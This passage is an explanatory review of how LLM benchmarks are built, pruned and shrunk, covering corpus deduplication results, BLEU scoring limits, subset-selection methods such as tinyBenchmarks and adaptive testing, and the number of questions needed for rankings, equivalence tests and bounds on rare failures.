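| 12,252 | 48% | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.312 | 0.174 | 0.247 |
| 11,776 | 46% | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.296 | 0.182 | 0.245 |

In Chen and colleagues' results, cutting the corpus to 46.4% of its size improved Vicuna-13B's score by 0.001, left Llama3-8B's unchanged, and slightly worsened the other three models' scores. These results don't support their claim that the cut improved scores in 80% of trials.

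The 80% figure appears only when all seven smaller corpora are pooled. That gives 35 comparisons with the full corpus, of which 25 are improvements, three are ties and seven are declines. The share of improvements is 80% if ties are counted as improvements (28 of 35) and 71% if they are not (25 of 35).

The results for moderate cuts are better than the headline claim. With 66%, 74% or 82% of the corpus, all five models scored higher than with the full version. Vicuna-13B gained the most, while the gains for Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and GLM4-9B ranged from about 1% to 8%. A plausible reason is that the search tool passed five passages to the model, so several near-copies of one staff page could crowd out the passage with the answer.

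Some of the scores move too erratically for corpus size to explain them. Increasing the corpus from 18,714 to 19,498 entries nearly doubled Vicuna-7B's score and cut GLM4-9B's by more than a third. Adding another 1,323 entries reversed both changes, and adding 1,000 more brought them back. Something other than the amount of text may have differed between these runs. The experiment also had no comparison run with the same number of entries deleted at random, so it can't separate the effect of removing repeats from the effect of having less text to search.

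If the moderate gains are real, they would mean that the university's chatbot works better with a tidier collection, which is useful to know when building a chatbot. But changing the collection also changes the task the models face, so the gains would not show that the benchmark had become a better measure of the models.

Chen and colleagues claim that the method matches conventional benchmarks with 1.7% of the questions and 46.4% of the corpus together. But they changed only one threshold at a time in the experiment and report no result with both cut.

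### What the scores can and cannot register

PolyBench scores open-ended answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap. BLEU-2 counts the single words and two-word sequences that an answer shares with the reference, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words. If the reference is "four weeks' notice", an answer of "28 days" is correct but gets no credit.

The paper's main results show how misleading this can be. The builders trained some models, including Vicuna-13B, further on the university's texts and on answers from its forum and frequently asked questions. When both models used search, Vicuna-13B then scored 0.423 on BLEU-2 and GPT-4 scored 0.364. Yet Vicuna-13B answered only 52% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, about as well as guessing, while GPT-4 answered 79% correctly. On multiple-choice questions, Vicuna-13B scored 52% and GPT-4 scored 78%. Vicuna-13B had probably learned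 to write like the reference answers without learning many more of the facts.

Human ratings in the paper also disagreed with BLEU. This weakens both pruning experiments on PolyBench, which scored answers by word overlap alone. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between corpora may reflect phrasing as much as correctness.

The pruning experiments are also limited by their choice of models. All five had between 7 and 13 billion parameters and were already old when the revised paper appeared. Newer models may be much better at ignoring repeated passages, so they could gain less from trimming the corpus.

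The university is also an unusually easy domain to cover, because its records are finite and the builders could collect a large part of them. In medicine or law, the corpus is a sample of a much larger body of text, so even if the questions cover the whole corpus, it is still unclear how much of the domain the corpus misses. The MedQA check does not address this, because it pruned a finished exam instead of building a new one from medical texts.

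### The case for measuring gaps

These weaknesses are more in the experiments than in the basic idea. Unlike a question count, a density map can show that questions cluster on a few topics. It can show this before anyone pays for more questions, even in a domain with no written list of topics.

The gaps Comp-Comp looks for exist in well-known benchmarks. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes an automatic method for finding concepts that a benchmark misses or rarely tests. In SWE-Bench's software tasks, compilation and computer security were among the most neglected concepts. None of the twelve projects behind the test is a compiler or a security tool, so adding more tasks from those projects would not have filled the gap. MMLU lacked questions on the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

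Measuring also takes little time. Kjorvezir and colleagues embedded about 3,000 questions with three large models under different settings. The 24 runs took 53 minutes in total on two graphics processors, about twice as long as an expert needs to check a single difficult question.

The best evidence that embeddings can beat random selection comes from Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*. They gathered 61,498 questions from 35 benchmarks and the results of 18 leading models, then tried to choose a small set that would reproduce the models' full scores. Their method maximizes

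f(A) = Σ_i max_{j in A} w_ij

where A is the chosen set and w_ij is the similarity between questions i and j. Every question in the pool is represented by the most similar question in A, and the sum measures how well A represents the whole pool. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, calculated separately for five abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and then averaged.

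| Way of choosing | Error with 80 questions | Error with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| As far apart as possible | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Most representative | 14.1% | 11.3% |

Choosing representative questions did clearly better than random selection at both sizes. Choosing questions that were as far apart as possible did worse than random selection at 80 questions and only slightly better at 200. A question far from all the others may be odd, and it represents very little of the pool.

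This matters for Comp-Comp because it describes its target in two ways that call for different sets of questions. Making the questions follow the corpus resembles choosing representative questions, and making them uniform resembles spreading them out. On this evidence, the gap formula looks like a better guide than the uniform distribution, at least if the aim is to reproduce the scores of a larger set.

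The result appears to conflict with the finding that removing near-duplicates is no better than random selection, but the tasks differed. Kjorvezir and colleagues pruned one benchmark at a time, whereas Yao and colleagues chose from 35 very different benchmarks of unequal size, where a random draw of 80 questions comes mostly from the largest ones. Their main method also used information about which benchmark each question came from, though it still beat random selection without it. Embeddings probably help most when the material has distinct parts of very unequal size. Many domain corpora are like that, including a university's mixture of staff pages, course records and fee rules.

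### What would test the proposal

As a first check, Chen and colleagues could draw 1,000 random sets of 424 questions from their existing results, without collecting new model answers, and compare the Comp-Comp set with them. If its scores and rankings were closer to the full benchmark's than those of nearly all the random sets, density would be a useful guide for compression. They could test the corpus similarly by deleting random entries, though the models would have to answer the questions again.

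Testing whether Comp-Comp builds a better benchmark requires an independent standard. The housing association could draw 2,000 questions at random from its log of tenants' messages, have experts write the answers, and set these aside as the reference. Separate teams would then each write a 500-question test from the same corpus in the same number of working hours. Some teams would follow Comp-Comp, some would write questions about randomly chosen passages, and some would work from a topic plan. Each method would need several teams, since one team might write better questions than another regardless of method.

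At least 20 models would then take every test, including some that are only a few points apart. A method would do well if its tests gave scores near the reference scores and ranked the closely matched models correctly. For a model that scores 70%, random error alone would typically put the score on a random set of 500 questions about 2.3 points away from the score on the 2,000 reference questions, so a single good result would mean little. A builder could skip the density calculations if Comp-Comp did no better than random passages over many models and teams. If it beat random passages but not the topic plan, it would still be useful where no such plan exists.

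Parts of this design are already in use. *BenchBench* (2026) tests machine-written benchmarks on a fixed panel of ten models, though the paper acknowledges that ten may be too few. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) includes the kind of control that Comp-Comp lacks. It looks for gaps in difficulty rather than topic, and has a language model rewrite existing questions to fill the three largest gaps in each of eight benchmarks. Three new questions per benchmark shrank those gaps by an average of 33%, out of a possible 35%, compared with 18% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget. This shows that a targeted search can fill gaps efficiently, but a smaller gap does not prove that the score is more accurate.

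Comp-Comp seems to have had little independent testing. Ling and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and did not cite it, perhaps because Comp-Comp is mainly a method for building benchmarks. They warn that questions that look diverse in embedding space may still test similar abilities. They also recommend making new benchmarks compact before release rather than pruning them afterwards, and Chen and colleagues had a similar aim.

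## Whether a small selected subset can replace a large benchmark

Comp-Comp picks questions by the meaning of their text. Most other methods for shrinking a benchmark pick a small subset using the results of source models, which have already answered the whole benchmark. A new model, the target model, answers only the subset, and a formula estimates its score on the full benchmark.

The savings can be large. According to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), putting one model through the HELM tests takes over 4,000 hours of processor time, or more than $10,000 in fees. Developers may also repeat a test dozens of times while training a model. But these methods reduce only the cost of running a test, because someone still has to write all the questions and put them to the source models before choosing the subset.

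### Random subsets

The simplest method is to draw questions at random and report the average. If the subset has k of the benchmark's N questions, the standard error of its score as an estimate of the full-benchmark score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1))

The second fraction is zero when the subset contains every question. If a model scores 70% on a 1,000-question benchmark, its score on a random 500 of those questions has a standard error of 1.4 points.

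This error measures only the distance from the full benchmark's score. The 1,000 questions are themselves a sample of those their writers might have produced, so their score has its own standard error of 1.4 points. The two errors combine to about 2.0 points, the same as for any other 500 independent questions.

### Anchor Points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) found in *Anchor Points* that a model's confidence in the right answer to one question often predicts its confidence on another. They studied 87 pairings of a model with a prompt on six classification tasks. For each pair of questions, they calculated how strongly confidence on one correlated with confidence on the other across the source models, which were the models used to select the questions. A clustering algorithm then picked a few questions, the anchors, so that every question in the benchmark correlated as strongly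 as possible with one of them.

Each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its cluster:

score = Σ (share of questions in cluster i) × (confidence on anchor i)

Suppose the housing association's questions fall into three clusters, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the total. If a chatbot assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 to the right answers for the three anchors, its score is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.79.

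With 1 to 30 anchors, this method ranked models better than random subsets of the same size did. On a test with 872 sentences, one model's answers to 30 anchors predicted its answers to the other 842 with 92% agreement. Vivek and colleagues wrote that they "do not aim to replace large benchmarks" and that the method can fail on a target model whose pattern of answers differs from the source models'.

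### tinyBenchmarks and item response theory

Item response theory explains each answer by the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the question. The curve with a difficulty and a discrimination for each question, which test designers use to find questions that separate models, belongs to this theory. *tinyBenchmarks* uses a version with several abilities:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α·θ − β)))

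Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, and α lists how much the question draws on each one. The product α·θ multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. A higher β makes the question harder. With only one ability, the formula reduces to the earlier curve, where α is the discrimination and β is the discrimination times the difficulty.

Suppose a chatbot has a reading ability of 2 and an arithmetic ability of 0.5. A question about late fees draws on them with weights of 0.5 and 2, and its β is 1. Then α·θ is 1 + 1 = 2. Subtracting β leaves 1, so the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. In practice the abilities have no names, because the fitting procedure finds whatever dimensions best explain the source models' results.

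Maia Polo and colleagues then cluster the questions by their fitted α and β and take the question nearest the center of each cluster. They use the target model's answers to these questions to estimate its abilities and predict its chance of success on every other question. If a chatbot gets 16 of 20 selected questions right and the formula predicts 75% on the remaining 180, its estimated score is (16 + 135)/200, or 75.5%. The best version combines this estimate with the weighted score on the subset. The subset score gets more weight as the subset grows, because its random error shrinks while any flaw in the fitted model remains.

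In 2024, the method used a collection of 395 models to estimate scores on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions from 100 selected ones, with an average error of about 2 points. The error stayed within 4 points for almost every model. For a model scoring near 70%, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and matching the method's accuracy would take a little over 300. The method's error rose only slightly for 40 models specialized in fields such as biology and finance, which is encouraging for domain tests. On a leaderboard of six tests, 30 questions per test seemed to be enough.

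### Adaptive testing

A fixed subset gives every model the same questions, though an easy question says little about a strong model and a hard one says little about a weak model. Adaptive testing chooses each question in light of the answers so far, as some computerized school exams do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use the single-ability curve and pick the question with the highest Fisher information:

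I = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the discrimination and P is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. The information is highest when P is 50%. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next question. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same rule to safety tests.

The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A question with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information when its difficulty matches the model's ability, so 25 such questions give a standard error of 0.2. If their difficulty is two units below the model's ability, each provides 0.07 units, and reaching the same standard error takes about 354 questions.

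Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then tested checkpoints of six other models on six benchmarks. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is the difference between a checkpoint's ranks on two benchmarks of the same ability. Variation is how much the score fluctuates between checkpoints, relative to its overall change.

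| Questions | Rank distance, random | Rank distance, adaptive | Variation, random | Variation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions did slightly better than 500 random ones on rank distance and much better on variation. Most of the gain in rank distance came from scoring by ability instead of accuracy, since 50 random questions scored by ability already reached a rank distance of 11.1. The lower variation came mainly from choosing the questions adaptively.

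The number of questions can also vary. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once its standard error was small enough, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through it.

Adaptive testing has drawbacks for a small domain benchmark. Two models may answer different questions, so an evaluator can't subtract their scores question by question and has to rely on the fitted difficulties. Fitting them requires results from many models, and the housing association has only two chatbots. In addition, all questions that no source model solved get the same maximum difficulty, so the difficulties can't be used to rank those questions for a model stronger than the source models.

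### Which pairs of models a subset ranks correctly

A subset with an average error of 2 points may still put two particular models in the wrong order. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well subsets order pairs of models. They compared six ways of picking subsets, including Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and two kinds of random sampling, using the results of 470 models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and of 366 models on MMLU.

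They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in steps of half a point. For each group, they calculated agreement, the share of pairs whose order was the same on the subset as on the full benchmark. Their summary figure, the minimum detectable ability difference, is the smallest gap at which agreement reaches 80%. They averaged over 50 trials, each with a different split of the models and questions.

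| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest gap any method ranked reliably with 10 questions | Subset size at which random sampling caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 3 points | About 250 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 3.5 points | About 250 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 6 points | About 250 |
| GPQA | 448 | 6.5 points | 200 |

The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard, but its detailed results give 6. Anchor Points produced these best results, and the other methods did much worse with a subset of this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points with 10 questions, while random sampling needed 20 points. With 500 questions, both needed only 2 points.

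For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no 10-question subset ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 500 questions, several methods, including random sampling, did so more than 90% of the time.

Anchor Points stopped improving as subsets grew and had the largest detectable gaps at 1,000 questions. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its uneven clusters are the cause. When it selected 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single question and the largest tenth of the clusters held half the benchmark. Each anchor from those large clusters therefore represented many other questions.

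The 80% standard here is easier to meet than the one in the earlier calculations of test size, which also required the measured gap to be statistically significant. For a random subset, ordering two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant difference 80% of the time requires 2.80 standard errors. If a random subset correctly orders models 2 points apart 80% of the time, the models would have to be nearly 7 points apart for the same subset to give a buyer significant evidence as often.

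### What a high rank correlation hides

Researchers often judge a subset by Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of models that it puts in the wrong order:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in the wrong order / all pairs)

Suppose one in ten pairs of models on a leaderboard is less than 2 points apart. A subset that orders those close pairs by chance and all the others correctly gets 5% of pairs wrong, so τ is 0.90. A subset can therefore have a high τ and still be useless for choosing between two similar models.

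With 10 questions, the smallest gap between models that Anchor Points could rank reliably was about 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, but its correlation was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA. Scores ran from 25 to 75 on BIG-Bench Hard and only from 21 to 45 on GPQA, so far more pairs of models were close together on GPQA.

Buyers usually choose among models of similar size and price. Yauney and colleagues therefore looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs too close to rank reliably.

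The same arithmetic explains why small subsets seem good at finding the best model. With 25 questions, about two thirds of the top model's comparisons were with models far enough away in score to rank reliably, versus only a third for a model in the middle of the ranking.

Yauney and colleagues also held back half of each benchmark and checked whether subsets chosen from the other half could rank models on it. The subsets ranked models almost as well on the held-back half as on the half they came from when the method chose from a whole benchmark, but slightly worse when it chose from each subject separately. Someone shrinking a narrow domain test should expect a result closer to the one for separate subjects.

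### When the new model is better than the old ones

People most want a quick test when a new model comes out, and new models are often better than the source models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one experiment, they used a random 75% of the models as source models. In the other, they used the worst-scoring half as source models and the top 30% as target models. The table gives the average error in points.

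| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Better models, 50 questions | Better models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random, with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random, with regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
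| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For models similar to the source models, the most useful step was learning from the source models how results on the subset relate to the full score. A regression on randomly chosen questions beat methods based on careful question selection. For models better than the source models, the same regression was off by more than 13 points, and quadrupling the number of questions barely helped, because the regression had been fitted only to weaker models.

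AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat a plain random average in both experiments. It uses the source models to predict the target model's result on each question, then corrects the plain average:

estimate = subset average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on the other questions − predicted average on the subset)

Suppose a chatbot gets 80% on 50 of the housing association's 200 questions. The regression predicts 78% on those 50 and 74% on the other 150, which suggests that the subset was a little easy. The estimate is 80 + 0.75 × (74 − 78), or 77%. If the predictions are useless, the correction tends toward zero and the plain average remains. This makes AIPW safe, but for better models it cut the average error by only about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

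Zhang and colleagues also write that no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions. Their averages support this for better models, where estimates from 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. But for similar models, both regressions on 50 questions had smaller errors than a plain average of 100, which was off by 3.3 points.

These results seem to conflict with *tinyBenchmarks*, which reported errors below 2 points on MMLU for models newer than its source models. But newer models are not always much better, and many on the public leaderboard were probably variants of older ones. In Zhang and colleagues' harder experiment, tinyBenchmarks did not collapse as the regressions did, but it did no better than the average score on a random sample of questions.

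### Improved methods in 2026

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that regression matters most but find that careful selection can still help. Their method adds one question at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

I(question, full score) / average I(question, questions already chosen)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one result reduces uncertainty about another. The method favors questions that help predict the full score without duplicating information from the questions already chosen. Its regression also uses pairs of questions, since getting both questions in a pair right may be more informative than the two results considered separately.

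With 30 or more source models, this method gave smaller errors and better rankings than the alternatives on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. But it underestimated the best models' scores and overestimated the worst models' scores, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it on models far outside the range of the source models. When they repeated the test on stronger models, the AIPW approach did best, as Zhang and colleagues had found.

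*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on 70 benchmarks. The table gives their average errors, in points, on the 44 text benchmarks.

| Share of questions kept | Random | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points | BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 7.45 | 7.68 | 6.27 |
| 5% | 4.60 | 4.94 | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.26 | 6.78 | 2.67 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 2.26 | 6.41 | 1.73 |
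| 50% | 1.05 | 1.45 | 4.72 | 0.85 |

Most random subsets had small errors, but a few were far off. An easy subset raises every model's score, so testing more models doesn't average this error out. It distorts rankings much less than it distorts scores.

Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, which draws many random subsets from a large pool of questions. A few inexpensive "probe" models answer every question once, and a program keeps the subset on which their scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. The housing association could do this with two or three free models and its 200 questions, without needing results from a hundred other models.

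BestRand's improvement over a plain random subset is small enough that adding more questions can match it. A plain random subset with 15% of the questions had an average error of 2.51 points, compared with 2.67 for BestRand with 10%. BestRand is more useful for protecting against an unlucky draw, because it cut the risk of large errors by about half compared with competing methods.

People building benchmarks in narrow fields may have only incomplete records of how earlier models answered. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method that can learn from such records even when the models answered different questions.

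### A faithful subset keeps the benchmark's faults

All of these errors are measured against the full-benchmark score, as if that score were correct. A subset that reproduces it perfectly also reproduces the effect of any errors in the answer key, and it leaves untested any topics the benchmark omits. The match shows that an evaluator could predict the overall result without the other questions, but it is not evidence that the full benchmark was sound.

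A bad benchmark may be easier to shrink than a good one. If a program wrote 10,000 variants of a few questions about a lease, a model's score on a handful of them would predict its score on the full set almost exactly. A test that covered every kind of problem tenants have would be harder to shrink, because success on one topic would be a weaker predictor of success on the others.

Whole benchmarks can be redundant too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses 133 benchmarks to study how well a model's score on one can be predicted from its scores on others. If general tests predicted scores on a legal benchmark, the reason could be that legal skill rises with general ability, or that the legal benchmark measures general reading skill instead of legal skill. The accuracy of the prediction could not show which explanation is correct.

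In a smaller test, each flawed question also has more effect on the score. If the answer key is wrong for one of 25 equally weighted questions, a model that answers all of them correctly loses 4 percentage points. Hardy and colleagues warn that one or two poor questions can decide the order of leading models. But a small test is short enough for experts to read closely.

Some selection methods try to improve on the full benchmark instead of reproducing it, as with the MMLU subjects chosen for signal-to-noise ratio. Adaptive testing can do this by avoiding questions with low discrimination, many of which have wrong answer keys. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Such a method has to be judged against a standard outside the benchmark, and they used a second benchmark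 of the same ability. For the housing association, a better standard would be a set of real tenants' questions with answers checked by staff.

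## How many questions each purpose needs

The right size for a test depends on what people will use the scores to decide. The table shows how many independent questions each of several purposes needs when models score near 70%.

| Purpose | Standard | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rough level of one model | Margin of 10 points either way | 81 |
| More exact level of one model | Margin of 3 points | 896 |
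| Ranking well-separated models | Detect a 10-point gap | about 165 |
| Close comparison of two models | Detect a 2-point gap | about 4,100 |
| Scores for eight subfields | Margin of 5 points in each | 2,584 |
| Proof that two models are equivalent | Within 2 points, if only one is right on 14% of questions | about 3,000 |
| Bound on rare failures | Failure rate below 1%, with no failures seen | about 300 |

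The margins come from 95% intervals. The comparison rows use Miller's sample-size formula with 80% power. They also use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

### Rankings and close comparisons

A ranking needs few questions if the models' scores are far apart. With 165 questions, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is 3.6 points, so two models 10 points apart would come out in the wrong order about once in 400 tests.

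*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) chose the size of its programming test by checking how well sets of different sizes ranked models. Given a short Python function, a model must either predict the output for a given input or find an input that produces a given output. A language model wrote 102,000 candidate functions, and a program filtered out those that would be hard to work through without notes. The researchers then drew random sets of different sizes from about 1,700 functions and measured how often a weaker model beat a stronger one. They settled on 800 functions, which were enough to keep the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama ahead of the 13-billion version.

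At that size, the choice of functions added about 1.5 points of noise to a model's score, while randomness in the answers added only about 0.2. The second figure is probably low because most models generated up to 100 answers per function. Writing too many questions and then cutting the excess made sense here because a program could write more at almost no cost, and a smaller test is cheaper to run. A builder who pays experts would do better to start with a small pilot and add questions until the noise is low enough.

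CRUXEval's 800 questions were too noisy for the developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, who needed to compare versions of a model during training that often differ only slightly. They considered CRUXEval's subject important but left the benchmark out of their average programming score, because its noise would have made the average less useful.

They also switched from 1,000-question subsets to full test sets where available. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous generation, used 1,000 of the 3,610 questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Using all 3,610 nearly halves the standard error. Heineman and colleagues had found that some benchmarks gained little beyond 1,000 questions, but the extra questions already existed, so even a small gain could be worth the computing time.

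Adding questions did not solve every problem, so the Olmo 3 developers dropped some benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, models usually swung between favoring the more common answer and the less common one, so changes in the score were a poor measure of progress.

Researchers can also calculate how many questions they need before collecting any data. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares how much chatbots flatter users when people reach them through an app or through a programming interface. The researchers calculated that they needed 796 observations per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 57%, and they used 1,000 prompts for each part of the benchmark. Their calculation treated the conditions as separate samples. By Wang's rule, a paired comparison on the same prompts would need only about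 400.

Without paired results, even a very large test can look too small. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested the gaps between nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. By Wang's rule, a paired test would probably have found all three gaps significant. Publishing the results for each question would have helped about as much as doubling the number of questions.

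### A plan for eight subfields

Suppose a legal test covers eight subfields, such as housing law and employment law, and models score near 70%. The number of questions for a given margin is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

An overall margin of 3 points requires 0.21 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 896, questions. If buyers want a margin of 5 points in every subfield, they need 323 questions per subfield, or 2,584 in total. The overall margin then falls to 1.8 points if the subfields count equally.

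Some uses of subfield scores need more questions. The chance that at least one of the eight intervals misses the true accuracy is 34%. Making all eight correct 95% of the time takes about 628 questions per subfield, or 5,024 in total. A 5-point margin also doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a 5-point gap between two models. Detecting one in each subfield with 80% power takes about 660 questions per subfield, or 5,280 in total.

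These figures assume independent questions. If the builder writes five questions per document and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the builder needs about 4,650 questions instead of 2,584. With only 2,584, the margin in each subfield would be 6.7 points instead of 5.

As Qiu points out, a team with a fixed budget has to choose how many sources to use as well as how many questions to write. The next table shows this choice for the legal test, assuming that finding and reading a document takes an hour and that writing and checking a question takes half an hour. Every row gives the same 5-point margin.

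| Questions per document | Design effect | Questions | Documents | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,584 | 2,584 | 3,876 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3,101 | 1,550 | 3,101 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3,618 | 1,206 | 3,015 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4,651 | 930 | 3,256 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7,235 | 724 | 4,341 |

Using more documents reduces the number of questions, but the extra reading eventually costs more than it saves. The cheapest number of questions per document is

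V = √((cost of a document / cost of a question) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

In this example it is √(2 × 4), or about 2.8. If documents were ten times as expensive as questions, it would be about six. If ρ were 0.5 and the costs stayed the same, it would be between one and two.

Because each document counts as at most five independent questions at ρ = 0.2, a subfield needs at least 65 documents to reach the 5-point margin. If only 60 suitable documents exist and they represent a larger body of law, the builder must accept a wider margin or merge the subfield with another. If buyers need only the overall score, with a 3-point margin, about 1,610 questions from 323 documents would be enough.

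### Showing that two models are equivalent

A company may want to replace a model with a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The company wants evidence that the compressed version performs almost as well. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a large difference.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual solution. The evaluator first chooses a margin, m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then runs two tests, one to rule out that the new model is worse by m or more and one to rule out that it is better by m or more. If both possibilities are ruled out, the evaluator can treat the models as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m.

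The number of questions depends on the disagreement rate, q, which is the share of questions that only one of the models gets right. On each question, the difference between their scores is +1, 0 or −1. If the models are equally accurate, the average difference is zero, so the variance is the average of the squared differences. The square is 1 when only one model is right and 0 otherwise, which makes the variance equal to q. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, therefore uses

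n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²

Singh estimated q from 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The table gives the results for a margin of 2 points.

| Benchmark | Median accuracy | Median disagreement rate | Questions, Singh's formula | Questions for 80% power | Singh's formula without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49% | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 | 7,727 |
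| GPQA | 37% | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 | 7,233 |

With pairing, MMLU needs 2.9 times as many questions as GPQA because its disagreement rate is 2.9 times as high. Difficulty explains little of this difference. GPQA is harder, but without pairing, where the number of questions needed depends on accuracy, the two benchmarks need almost the same number.

The higher rate on MMLU may be due to the models compared rather than to MMLU itself. The MMLU comparisons come mostly from models that hobbyists and other volunteers compressed around 2023, and the typical disagreement rate in that group was 13.7%. The GPQA comparisons appear to come entirely from one company's newer releases, where the typical rate was 4.8%. Testing a well-compressed recent model on MMLU might therefore take far fewer than 2,164 questions. But when Singh compressed four newer models in two ways, the two versions of each disagreed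 on 11% to 19% of MMLU questions. A buyer should measure the rate in a pilot with the two models being compared.

Singh's formula also gives too few questions for the intended 80% power. Even when two models are truly equal, the equivalence test can fail because the measured gap is too large in either direction. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, the evaluator can allow only 10% on each side, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, as in Lakens's formula. With Singh's question counts, the test has a 60% chance of success. The number of questions needed also rises quickly if the models differ slightly. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse, showing that it is within 2 points on MMLU takes about 8,700 questions.

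Singh then examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of the sources had stated a margin in advance, and none had released the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. The number of questions was a smaller problem, since ten of the 11 claims with enough information to assess were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin.

Even strong evidence that two models are equivalent applies only to their average accuracy. One compressed model scored the same as its original on 198 geography questions, but each got 34 questions right that the other got wrong. If the housing association depends on its chatbot giving correct advice about gas leaks, it should check those answers separately before switching to a compressed version.

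### Putting a limit on rare failures

Suppose the association asks its chatbot 300 questions about gas leaks and every answer is safe. This doesn't show that the chatbot never fails, but it does limit how often it is likely to. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

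Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

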